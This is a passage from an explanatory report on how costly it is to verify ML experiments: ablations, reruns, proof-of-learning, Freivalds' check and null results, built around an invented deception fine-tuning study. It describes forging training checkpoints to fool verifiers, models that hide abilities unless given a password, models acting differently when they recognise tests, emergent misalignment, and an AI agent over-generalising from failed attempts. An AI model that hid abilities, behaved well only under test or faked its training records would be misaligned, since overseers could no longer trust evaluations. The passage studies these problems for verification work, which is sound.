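Rerunning an experiment with new seeds also repeats any error in the measurement. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that all 12 of their fine-tuned models did worse than the original on commonsense questions, by 3 points. Fine-tuning seemed to have made the models forget something, but when the same questions restricted how the models could answer, the fine-tuned models did 1.7 points better than the original.

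### Ablations

If the deception rate stays near 10% with every new seed, the fine-tuning probably does lower the measured rate. To attribute the drop to the honest conversations, the checker still needs an ablation that uses the same number of ordinary conversations instead.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran a control like this. They had chosen 15,607 training examples for their well-structured reasoning and predicted this would raise the score by more than 2 points. The model scored 69.5 with the selected examples and 69.0 with the same number chosen at random. The 0.5-point gap is far smaller than the variation between seeds, so the selection had no detectable benefit.

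Some ablations need only new answers from a model that has already been trained. In an early run, one of their models scored 17.5 points lower on Greek questions than on English ones. This suggested that it reasoned worse in Greek, but the English questions were easier. When they used the same questions and changed only the language of the reasoning, the model scored 1.4 points higher in Greek, a difference well within chance.

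An ablation that changes the training usually needs its own full run, unless a smaller run can replace it. Suppose the deception team's method has six parts, such as the honest conversations, a filter that removes poor examples and a special learning schedule, and the report claims that all six help. Each run takes ten machine-hours, and the checker uses five seeds.

| What the checker trains | Versions | Runs with five seeds | Machine-hours |
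|---|---|---|---|
| The full method | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| The full method, and six versions that each lack one part | 7 | 35 | 350 |
| Every combination of the six parts | 64 | 320 | 3,200 |

If the team trained its final model once, removing the parts one at a time takes 35 times as much computing as the run that produced the result. This test, in the second row, can also give the wrong answer. If two parts do the same job, removing either one changes nothing, so both look useless even though the method needs one of them. The test in the third row solves this but takes more than nine times as much computing as the one in the second.

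The comparison is fairer if it counts everything the team ran, because the team may have trained dozens of models before choosing one, and a checker doesn't have to repeat that search. If the team did the 35 runs itself and released the models and logs, the checker can repeat a few runs and inspect the rest. Ablations take more work to check than to produce mainly when the team claims that each part matters without testing it.

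These runs need little of the checker's attention once a script starts them. On ten machines, 350 machine-hours take 35 hours. The wait matters more when someone needs one result to choose the next run. In *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (Zheng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), agents designed database software, and testing each candidate under different loads took about four hours. The agents needed each result to plan the next design, so the work took weeks.

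### Writing the code again

A reimplementation can expose bugs that the other three kinds of repetition reproduce, such as the script that counts blank answers as honest. It takes nearly as much work as redoing the experiment, and the new code can have its own bugs.

Nadgir and colleagues' tests give an idea of how often that happens. When the original code failed to run, some agents repaired it and others wrote their own. Repairs led to the right answer in 95% of 269 attempts, and rewrites in 68% of 59. The agents may have rewritten the code mostly in harder cases, but the gap was about the same on the 26 papers where they tried both (96% against 68%).

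People also find it much harder to work from the paper alone. Alizadeh and colleagues report that on PaperBench, which tests this, human experts scored 41% and the best agent 27%. In the trial by Brodeur and colleagues, teams without AI that had the data and code reproduced the results 94% of the time, although that trial used a different measure and covered other fields.

Suppose 70% of original results are right, as in the earlier invented case, and 68% of reimplementations are right. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that two wrong results never match. In 100 cases, both are right and match in about 48. They differ in the other 52, and the original is right in 22 of those and wrong in 30. So a match is strong evidence that the original is right, but after a mismatch the original is still right about 43% of the time.

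If the team released its code and the model's answers, the checker can swap parts of the original experiment into the rerun to find the source of a mismatch. Running the new grading script on the team's saved answers takes minutes and shows whether the two scripts give different scores. If the scores match, the checker can run the team's training data through the new training code. Without the original files, the checker has to ask the team for help or search the new code for a mistake that may not be there.

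## Can a smaller or partial rerun replace the full one?

Testing the deception result with five seeds per fine-tune takes about 100 machine-hours. A checker can reduce this by using fewer prompts, repeating only parts of the training, training a smaller model, or stopping training earlier. Each of these can lead the checker to reject a sound result or accept a wrong one, but the checker can often estimate that risk beforehand.

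### Fewer prompts

On 500 prompts, the drop from 20% to 10% had a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. On 100 prompts, the standard error is the square root of (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9)/100, or 5 points. By the usual convention, a difference is significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 9.8 points with 100 prompts. If the true drop is 10 points, the checker will measure a drop smaller than 9.8 points, and so miss the effect, about half the time.

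Using fewer prompts mainly saves people's time. One person can read 200 answers in a little over three hours, compared with nearly 17 hours for all 1,000. Training still takes ten machine-hours.

A hundred prompts are enough to expose a large error. If the fine-tuned model deceives on 10% of prompts, it will deceive on 20 or more of a random hundred only about once in 500 tries. A checker who finds that the released model deceives on 20 of them therefore has good reason to doubt the reported 10%.

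The checker can also get a more precise estimate from the same prompts by comparing answers before and after fine-tuning prompt by prompt, as Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The 5-point standard error treats the two sets of answers as independent. If fine-tuning changes the answers to 10 of every 100 prompts from deceptive to honest and never does the reverse, the standard error of the drop on 100 prompts is 3 points, and the checker misses the effect less than 10% of the time. The gain is smaller if some answers change in the other direction.

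Miller gives a formula for the number of questions:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference the checker wants to detect. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. ω² measures how much the gap between the two models varies from question to question. The σ² terms measure how much each model's answers to the same question vary, and K is the number of answers per question.

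Asking each question several times reduces the σ² terms. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Repeated answers can help a lot because, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found, the variation between a model's answers is usually larger than the variation from the choice of questions. New questions help more, if the checker has them. By the same formula, using the same total number of answers on 1,980 different questions would lower the smallest detectable difference to about 4 points.

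Similar questions add less information than independent ones. On a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large as it would be if the questions were independent. Suppose the team's 500 prompts are 50 situations in ten wordings each, and the correlation between answers to different wordings of one situation is 0.5. A rerun of 100 prompts then gives about as much information as 18 independent prompts if it uses all ten wordings of ten situations, or 67 if it uses two wordings of every situation.

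A checker who plans a rerun from a published standard error may use too few prompts. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The number of prompts needed grows with the square of the standard error, so the checker would need roughly three to six times as many as planned.

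Benchmark developers try to improve on a random sample by picking the most informative tasks. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a 40-task subset that needs 17% as many runs as the full test. The subset ranked the 24 entries in almost the same order as the full test, but their scores differed by 2.3 points on average and by up to 9.8. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a subset can rank systems correctly and still predict their scores badly. A subset like this might be enough to show that fine-tuning reduced deception, but an error of 9.8 points would be as large as the reported drop.

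The developers chose the 40 tasks that best reproduced the full scores, which don't exist yet for a new experiment. The same problem limits *EarlyEval* (2026), a method that stops each task early and predicts whether the agent would have succeeded. It reproduced the ranking of 16 agents almost exactly, but it had learned from recorded attempts by other agents on the same benchmarks.

*How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) judges a partial test by whether it leads to the same decision as the full one, and allows a comparison to remain unresolved. Someone checking a report with 100 prompts could similarly decide in advance which results would confirm the report, which would contradict it, and which would call for more prompts.

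### Repeating parts of a training run

Training programs usually save *checkpoints*, copies of the model's weights made at regular intervals, so that a crash doesn't destroy the whole run. A checker can load one checkpoint, repeat the next segment of training with the same data in the same order, and compare the resulting weights with the next checkpoint. The two sets of weights should match except for rounding differences.

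The checker can repeat any segment without repeating the ones before it, and can repeat many at once. If the team saved 100 checkpoints during its ten-hour run, one every six minutes, a checker with 100 machines could repeat the entire run in about six minutes. The original team couldn't have done this because each segment had to wait for the previous one.

Most checkers will want to repeat only some segments. If a share f of the segments contains a fault and the checker repeats k segments at random, the chance of hitting at least one faulty segment is

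1 − (1 − f)^k

If 5% of the segments are faulty, rerunning 60 at random has about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty segment. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) gives an example in which 10% of 1,000 blocks are faulty and the checker repeats ten, so the chance is about 65%.

The number of segments needed depends on the share that are faulty and hardly at all on the length of the run. Sixty segments are 6% of a run with 1,000 segments and 0.06% of a run with 100,000, so for very long runs this kind of check takes far less computing than a redo. The saving is smaller for short runs. In the ten-hour run with 100 segments, five of them faulty, the checker would have to repeat 45 segments for a 95% chance of including at least one faulty one.

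Rare faults are also hard to find this way. If only one of 1,000 segments is faulty, a random sample of 60 has a 6% chance of including it, and the checker would need to sample 950 to have a 95% chance.

*KL Before and After Mixing* (2026) describes a similar check on trained components of models. The researchers chose 29 of their 216 saved checkpoints before recomputing anything. An executor with no part in the original work and no access to the stored results recomputed the results for those 29 from the weights, and the new results matched the stored ones almost exactly. For the other 187, the researchers relied on hashes, short codes that change if a file changes, to link the files to the results. They did not repeat any training. If one checkpoint had been faulty, a random choice of 29 would have had a 13% chance of including it.

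### Proof-of-learning and later attacks

Random sampling works less well when the trainer is trying to cheat. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way for the owner of a stolen model to prove that they trained it. The trainer logs the weights at regular intervals, the examples used in each step, the settings, and hashes of the data. The checker then repeats the segments in which the weights changed most, since a forger who skipped the training would probably have to make a large change somewhere. If each pass through the data has S steps and the checker repeats Q segments of k steps from each pass, the check takes Qk/S of the computing needed for training.

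Forgers can hide a large jump by dividing it into small ones. They mix two sets of weights in different proportions and present the mixtures as checkpoints. They can also start from weights already close to the final ones, or construct training data that push the weights toward the values they want.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, 2023) responded with tests that use a model's memory of its data. A model that has just trained on a passage predicts it better than similar text it hasn't seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. Mixed checkpoints don't show this pattern. The tests used 1% of the training data and added about 1.3% to the computation. Choi and colleagues also made the random seed depend on the data, so that a trainer can't freely choose the starting weights or the order of the examples.

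These tests can't detect extra training data that the trainer didn't declare, because the checker doesn't know which examples to test. Repeating an affected segment reveals the extra data, but the checker has to pick the right one. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods would miss modest additions in a few segments, and therefore can't rule out backdoors. The methods also don't cover reinforcement learning, where the training data don't exist in advance.

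*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to research. The trainer publishes a hash of each set of checkpoints before a random draw determines which segments the checker will repeat, so nobody can prepare just those segments. In tests on models with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, repeating the sampled segments took less than 1.5 seconds per submission. But the whole check took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as retraining the model once, mostly because the checker first trained a reference model, partly to judge whether the statistics of a submitted run looked normal. When fabricated runs copied real statistics, none of the statistical detectors tested could distinguish them from honest runs, and only repeating segments exposed them.

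All these methods check whether the trainer ran the declared program, so they miss a silent bug in that program, as an ordinary rerun does. To find it, the checker can repeat a segment with independently written code, much as TTrace compares a single training step with a trusted version. If the bug affects every step, repeating any one segment will probably expose it. The checker still has to write the code, but doesn't have to repeat the whole training run.

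### Finding the first disagreement

When two people run the same program and get different results, they can find where the runs diverged without repeating everything. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for this, based on an older method called *refereed delegation*. Suppose two runs of 8,000 steps end with different weights. Each side sends a referee hashes of 20 checkpoints, taken every 400 steps, and the referee finds the first pair that differs. Both sides repeat the 400 steps leading up to that checkpoint, saving checkpoints every 20 steps, and then repeat the 20 steps in which they first differ, with a checkpoint after each one. They have then repeated about 5% of the run and know the first step at which they disagreed. The referee finds the first operation within that step that gave different results and recomputes only that operation.

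The referee gets the right answer if at least one side ran the program correctly. If both sides used code with the same silent bug, their results will agree and the referee won't catch it.

The method doesn't replace a full rerun, because somebody still has to run the whole program a second time, but it shortens the search for the cause of a mismatch. It needs both runs to match to the last bit, which means fixing the order of the additions. On one type of GPU, this made training a Llama model with a billion weights take 67% longer. The software worked only for runs on a single GPU. An independent reimplementation would usually round differently from the first step, so the method can't directly locate bugs in one.

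A cryptographic proof can show that a training program ran correctly without a second run. The trainer produces the proof, which is quick to check. But Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as running the program. For a network with 125 million weights, generating the proof took about 15 minutes per training step. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) still describes proving every step for a large language model as impractical, and instead proves claims about the finished model.

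### Freivalds' check

Most of the computation in training a neural network is multiplying *matrices*, which are tables of numbers, and the results can be checked much faster than they can be recomputed. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns by the standard method takes about n³ multiplications of individual numbers. Freivalds' algorithm checks a claimed product without recalculating it.

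Suppose a program has to multiply these two matrices:

A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8]

A program multiplying matrices A and B should return [19 22; 43 50], where the semicolon separates the rows, but it returns C = [19 22; 43 51]. The checker picks a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If r is (1, 1), then Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93), but Cr is (41, 94), so C is wrong. If r is (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), and the checker misses the error. Two of the four possible lists expose the error.

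*Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) explains that a wrong matrix product passes one round of Freivalds' check at most half the time. Each round needs only three multiplications of a matrix by a list of numbers. With a new random list each round, a wrong product passes ten rounds less than once in a thousand times. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the standard method of multiplying them takes 10¹² multiplications and ten rounds of checking take 3 × 10⁹, or about 330 times fewer. Measurements in *Kernel Contracts* (2026) show that the check's share of the computing falls as matrices grow. The share is larger with the 16-bit numbers that large training runs use, because GPUs are especially fast at multiplying large matrices in that format.

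*Maverick* (2026) points out that when a program multiplies a matrix by a single list, the check takes as much work as the calculation, so it saves nothing. *Slalom* (2018) avoids this by processing many inputs together, which turns the lists into a matrix. The checker also has to allow for rounding, so a very small error can pass.

Freivalds' check works because the question and the answer contain everything the checker needs, as with a Sudoku. But it confirms only the arithmetic. If a program swaps the rows and columns of a weight table and then multiplies correctly, every product passes the check. In most of the silent bugs described earlier, the computer likewise does the wrong calculation correctly.

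### Smaller models and shorter training

Training a smaller model saves the most computing. For models that use all their weights on every token, the computing per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights. With a model a tenth of the size, removing the six parts of the deception method one at a time would take about 35 machine-hours instead of 350, but the result might not be the same.

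Research on emergent misalignment gives evidence on both sides. In 2025, Turner and colleagues created small models that show the effect, so that it could be studied without training very large ones. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, followed that method with a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. After they fine-tuned it on risky financial advice, it gave harmful answers to unrelated, harmless questions. Researchers had first demonstrated the effect in GPT-4o, which may have about 200 billion weights, so it carried over to a much smaller model, though with different training data.

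The small model also made it practical to test an explanation for a surprising result. When Rao and colleagues retrained the misaligned model on sound financial advice, it seemed to recover after only 40 examples, and another round of risky advice no longer misaligned it. Then they noticed that the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. The difference in length would probably have affected a larger model too, but they didn't test one.

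Small models trained on insecure code mostly don't become misaligned. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the two open models with consistent misalignment have 235 billion and 671 billion weights, and larger models generally showed a stronger effect (a correlation of 0.67). Other researchers found no misalignment in a 32-billion-weight Qwen model trained on insecure code. After training on medical data, the same model gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time, and the 8-billion-weight version did so 0% to 9% of the time.

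A trend among small models can even lead to the wrong prediction about larger ones. Dickson and colleagues tested models with 1 to 32 billion weights and found that the larger ones were less misaligned, although this could be chance (p = 0.07). Anyone who extended that trend would have expected the largest models to be the safest.

Shorter training can also hide an effect. The fine-tuning runs in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* lasted 40 steps. In all seven runs that ended with a misaligned model, the misalignment was still undetectable at step 8. By then, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task of writing insecure code. A checker who stopped there would have skipped 80% of the training and concluded that the model had learned the task without becoming misaligned. In one of the other runs, the misalignment was still undetectable at step 32.

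A smaller model can also make an effect harder to detect. Suppose a small model deceives on only 4% of the team's prompts, and fine-tuning halves this to 2%, just as it halved the large model's rate from 20% to 10%. By Miller's formula, the checker needs about 1,140 prompts per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the small model's drop, if the two sets of answers are independent, compared with about 200 for the large model's. A checker should therefore measure how often the small model deceives before fine-tuning it.

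### What a failed small rerun means

If a checker finds no effect in a small rerun, the original result may be wrong, but a real effect can also fail to appear because there were too few prompts or because the small model behaves differently. The failure is stronger evidence against the original result if a real effect would usually have shown up in the rerun.

As in the earlier invented case, suppose 70% of results are right. Suppose also that when a result is wrong, the small rerun still finds the effect 5% of the time, by luck. The small rerun takes one machine-hour, and the checker does the full ten-hour run only if the small one finds no effect.

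| Chance that a real effect shows up in the small rerun | Chance the result is right if the small rerun finds the effect | Chance the result is right if it doesn't | Average machine-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 20% | 4.6 |
| 52% | 96% | 54% | 7.2 |
| 26% | 92% | 65% | 9.0 |

A rerun with 100 unpaired prompts has a 52% chance of detecting the 10-point drop. That chance falls to 26% if the effect is only 50% likely to exist in the small model. A failed rerun then lowers the chance that the result is right only from 70% to 65%, and the checker saves about 10% of the machine-hours.

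Finding the effect is much stronger evidence in all three cases, but only against errors that the rerun can expose, and it can't expose a faulty grader that both runs share.

A small rerun is more useful if the original team also runs the small version and publishes the result. The checker can then compare two runs of the same size, so a mismatch can't be explained by small models behaving differently from large ones. A match confirms only the small result, so the checker still has to decide whether to trust the team's full-size run, perhaps by repeating a few of its segments.

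## Why is it costly to confirm that an experiment found nothing?

When the original experiment reports a null result, checkers face the same doubt as after a failed small rerun. Suppose the invented deception team keeps fine-tuning until its model answers all 500 prompts honestly, and then reports that the model no longer deceives users. One prompt that produces a lie would refute this claim, and a reader could check this in a minute by trying the prompt. But no single prompt can confirm the claim, because the claim also covers every prompt that nobody has tried.

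The team's 500 honest answers have at least five possible explanations.

| Explanation | In the deception study | Check that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| There is no effect | The model never deceives | None directly; it becomes more likely as the checker rules out the others |
| Too few trials | The model deceives once in 1,000 answers, and 500 prompts missed it | Power calculation, then more prompts if necessary |
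| Broken test | The grader passes hedged lies as honest | Positive control: give the grader answers that are certainly deceptive |
| Too little elicitation | The model lies only under more pressure than these prompts apply | Stronger elicitation |
| The model behaves differently when tested | The model recognises the prompts as a test | New test conditions, such as records of ordinary use |

A power calculation takes minutes, and a positive control usually takes much less work than the experiment. But elicitation and testing under new conditions can go on indefinitely, because a checker can always think of another prompt or situation to try.

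### How many clean trials are enough

If a model deceives on a share p of prompts, the chance that n independent prompts all produce honest answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 1,000, a test of 500 prompts will find no deception about 61% of the time. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after such a result, statisticians usually set this chance to 5% and solve for p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the answer is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*: after zero events in n trials, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

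| Trials with no deception | Highest plausible rate | Time to read the answers at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 5 hours |
| 500 | 0.6% | 8 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 500 hours |

Even the lowest of these rates can matter. If a model gives a million answers a day and 1 in 10,000 is deceptive, that is 100 deceptive answers a day.

An automated grader can read the answers, but its mistakes weaken the result. If it catches only half of the lies, the highest plausible rate of lying doubles, so 30,000 clean answers rule out only rates above 1 in 5,000. False alarms do less harm because a person can check the flagged answers, whereas finding missed lies would require reading all the others. A grader that wrongly flags one honest answer in 1,000 will flag about 30 of the 30,000, which a person can read in half an hour.

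A single confirmed lie also raises the upper limit on the rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the team would need about 47,000 prompts to support the claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. All these figures hold only if the prompts are a random draw from the situations that matter. The checker would learn much less from 30,000 rewordings of 50 situations.

### A trial with too little power

Many null results come from comparing two groups, and these can take even more work to confirm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners learn laboratory skills that could be misused. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 had the internet without AI tools, and the other 77 also had models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and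 OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. Participants worked without guidance on five tasks for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks used non-hazardous materials but together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

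*Power* is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues expected success rates of 40.4% with the models and 18.8% without, and 75 people per group would have given them 90% power to detect that difference. But two of the core tasks were much harder than they expected, and the success rate without the models was only 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate to about 12.3%.

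Suppose a reader thought before the trial that doubled odds and no effect were equally likely. With 36% power, the trial comes out null 64% of the time if the effect is real and 95% of the time if it isn't. A null result therefore lowers the chance that the effect is real only from 50% to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.95), or about 40%. With the planned 90% power, it would have lowered the chance to about 10%.

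To confirm this null result with 90% power to detect the doubled odds, a repeat of the trial would need about 440 people per group. If everyone attended every session, that would take about 137,000 hours of participants' time, almost six times the roughly 24,000 hours of the original trial. A repeat smaller than the original would have even less power.

The existing data still contain some information about the effect's size. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to language models made people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so access might have reduced success by a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues conclude that a larger effect is unlikely, which is more useful than reporting only that they found no significant difference.

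The researchers also tracked how far participants got. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, and 68.8% of that group completed the cell culture task, compared with 55.3% of the other group (p = 0.059). Counting steps gives more information from the same participants than counting only those who finished everything. However, the step analysis was exploratory, and more progress might not lead to more completed projects.

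Hong and colleagues partly guarded against a broken test by lowering the threshold for one core task to match what their own staff could achieve with the supplies. They did this before they knew which participants had used AI. If experienced staff can't pass a test, beginners' failures on it are weak evidence about AI. A stronger positive control would be a third group with a human coach. If coached beginners also succeeded only 6% of the time, the tasks would be too hard to show any benefit from help.

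### From six failures to a general claim

The TabPFN agent in the shadow evaluation had to design an alarm that warns when TabPFN, the model for tables, has become less accurate on new data. The alarm couldn't use the correct answers for the new data, which often arrive late or never. It also had to use something specific to this type of model.

According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper claiming that signals from inside the model give no advantage over methods that use only its predictions. Viet Nguyen, lead author of the human researchers' paper on the same question, reviewed the agent's paper and called this a "proof by example" fallacy. One of the agent's own helpers had made the same objection in a review, that the failures of six hand-designed statistics don't prove there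 is no advantage. The agent typically responded to such criticism by adding caveats.

Nguyen agreed with part of the paper, because the signals the agent tried hadn't worked for him either. The agent was probably right about those signals but wrong to generalise from them. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does use the model's internals. It briefly retrains the last part of TabPFN to stay accurate on familiar rows with known answers while contradicting its own earlier predictions on the new rows. If the new rows resemble the familiar ones, these goals conflict and the error on the familiar rows stays high. If the new rows are very different, the model can do both, and that error drops. The method raises an alarm when the error is lower than in about 95% of practice runs on familiar data.

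Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues tested the method on 14 datasets with two models, TabPFN and the similar TabICL. Accuracy had dropped substantially on seven of the datasets. Taking the better of the two models each time, the method detected the drop at least 99% of the time on six of these and 71% of the time on the other. On the seven datasets where accuracy hadn't dropped much, it correctly raised no alarm at least 92% of the time on four and 76% on another, but almost always raised a false alarm on the remaining two. None of the 15 existing methods they compared it with did as well on both kinds of dataset. Picking the better model for each dataset makes the method look better than it is, and they tuned one setting using data they already knew had changed.

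Even so, one method with an advantage is enough to contradict the agent's general claim. The agent also claimed that nobody can detect a change in the relationship between the inputs and the correct answers when the inputs stay the same. The new method doesn't address that case, so this second claim may still be right.

A checker can run the new method's public code. But to refute the agent's paper, the checker would have had to invent a similar method. Rerunning the agent's six experiments would probably have produced six more failures. The later run with GPT-5.6 Sol also ended with a negative finding. Two failed searches are weak evidence that nothing works if neither included the idea that does.

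### How much elicitation changes the result

Kirgis and colleagues got a null result of their own when they found that the agents could not do open-ended research at the level of a leading conference. The failure could reflect the limits of the models or of the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Before the runs, the researchers asked 12 of their collaborators whether a stronger scaffold could fix such a failure. Three said yes, eight said maybe and one said no.

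The scaffold can make a large difference. Someone who had tried GPT-5.4 on CORE-Bench with only the weaker scaffold would have wrongly concluded that 17 of the 39 tasks were beyond the model. The model can also stop too early. Kirgis and colleagues mention a test of GPT-5.5 on another benchmark in which testers had to tell the agent to continue each time it stopped before its time ran out.

In the research study, more elicitation changed the quality of the work but not the verdict. Pilot runs without extended reasoning produced worse papers than the final runs, and the run with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold still failed in similar ways. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that neither agent in the main runs used even half of its budget for model calls, which makes it less likely that a larger budget would have changed the verdict. These checks make the null result more convincing,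 but the team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited that model's abilities in AI research.

Each further attempt at elicitation takes about as much work as the original run, and if the paper looks promising, an expert has to review it too. Hong and colleagues' trial has the same difficulty. Participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those in the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Testing whether better-trained users would get a different result would require a new trial.

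A positive control can test the team's elicitation methods. The checker could train a copy of the model to hide a known ability unless the prompt contains a password, then see whether the methods bring it out without the password. If they don't, the team's failure to find an ability in the original model is weak evidence that the ability is absent. If they do, the methods can recover this hidden ability, though another might be harder to find.

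The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents they were being evaluated, and acknowledge that this could have affected the results. Suppose the fine-tuned model recognises nine in ten of the team's prompts as tests and is always honest on those. Then only 3,000 of the 30,000 clean answers are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and the highest plausible rate of dishonest answers in that situation is 1 in 1,000, not 1 in 10,000. If it recognises every prompt, the 30,000 answers don't limit that rate. This matters most for claims that a model isn't secretly working against its developers.

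### A null result that researchers dispute

Sometimes everyone accepts the numbers but disagrees about what the null result covers. A *sparse autoencoder* is a tool for interpreting a language model by translating its internal activity into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The aim is for each feature to correspond to a concept people can understand, which researchers hoped would help them detect things such as deception or harmful requests.

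Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoder features helped to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used to train the detector. The features did worse than a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that works directly on the model's internal activity. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

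In a broader comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on 113 datasets and found that sparse autoencoders gave no consistent advantage over simpler methods. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they say that sparse autoencoders repeatedly looked promising at first, but the improvement disappeared when they tried harder to find a strong alternative. They say they can't rule out that sparse autoencoders are useful for tasks they didn't test.

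Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, was grateful for the DeepMind experiments but disputed the team's interpretation. He argued that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not make this kind of classifier work better on unfamiliar data. If he is right, the experiment could not have distinguished a good sparse autoencoder from a bad one, and its failure is stronger evidence against this use of interpretability than against the tool. Marks thought a fairer test would let people choose which features the classifier may use, based on their understanding of those features.

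A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision wasn't based on this experiment alone, since other practical applications had failed too and the tool had known defects, such as missing features. The team member would have accepted a result slightly below the linear probe's, but took the large gap as a sign that the tool had not found the right concepts.

Rerunning the experiments would not settle this, since neither side disputes the numbers. A positive control is more informative. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of these features, even though those designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. This supports the DeepMind team's doubts, because Marks's argument concerns a perfect tool and these were far from perfect. Artificial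 data may differ from a real model's activity in ways that matter, though. If a tool misses more than 90% of the features that are there, failing to find a "deception" feature in a model is weak evidence that the model has none.

### When a null result is cheap to check

Confirming a null result doesn't always take a large repeat. The deception team also claims that fine-tuning caused no loss of ability, and this can be fairly easy to check if the team states how large a loss it has ruled out. Suppose the model answers 70% of 2,000 questions correctly both before and after fine-tuning. The standard error of the difference is the square root of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3/2,000, or about 1.4 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 2.8. The team can therefore claim that any loss is smaller than 3 points. Showing that it is smaller than 1 point would take about 16,000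 questions.

For the positive control, the team damages a copy of the model until a much longer test shows a loss of 5 points. If the 2,000-question test works, it should detect that loss about 93% of the time. A checker with all three models doesn't need to repeat any training, but has to collect and mark 6,000 answers. A script can do this with an answer key.

The same approach works for deception if the claim is modest. Suppose the grader finds no deception in 300 of the model's answers, and the checker also gives it 30 answers known to be deceptive. If the grader flags all 30, by the rule of three it probably misses no more than 10% of similar lies. The highest plausible rate of deception is then roughly 3/(300 × 0.9), or 1.1%. The checker spends perhaps half an hour reading the 30 planted answers, instead of five hours reading the other 300.

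This is a good reply to the worry that null results always take a lot of work to confirm, and it applies to many routine claims. It works when the claim has a stated limit and someone can create a realistic example of what the test should detect. But if the 30 planted answers are all blatant lies, a grader that misses hedged lies will still flag all 30. The checker can add hedged lies to the control only if someone has thought of them.

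## How much of the project does a checker need to know?

Someone on the deception team may already know that the grader misses hedged lies. Perhaps they noticed a few while reading answers but never wrote it down. An outsider might need days to discover what the team member could explain in two minutes. Facts like this make up the project context.

Timed reruns mostly leave out the work of recovering it. In the trial by Nadgir and colleagues, for example, people could reproduce the chosen result without finding out what else the authors had tried. Someone deciding whether to believe the result needs to know more. The deception team might know any of these things:

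| Kind of context | Invented example | What it would tell a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Variants the team tried and dropped | It dropped a stricter grader after the improvement shrank to 3 points | The 10-point drop depends on the choice of grader |
| Why the team chose its settings | It stopped training early because the model then began refusing ordinary requests | The method works only within a narrow range |
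| Data the team knows to be faulty | The labels for 60 of the 500 prompts are wrong | Fine-tuning made the model less honest |
| What result would have surprised the team | Every earlier fine-tune, on any data, had lowered the rate to between 9% and 13% | A rate of 10% is little evidence for the honest conversations |

The faulty labels could arise like this. The prompts ask the model whether it has tested a piece of code, and the grader assumes that it never has. On 60 prompts, however, the test software ran the code automatically and showed the model the result. An engineer mentioned this in a meeting, but nobody corrected the labels. The original model truthfully said on all 60 that it had tested the code, and the grader marked those answers as deceptive. The fine-tuned model had learned to admit when it hadn't done something, so it falsely denied testing the code on all 60, and the grader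 marked those answers as honest.

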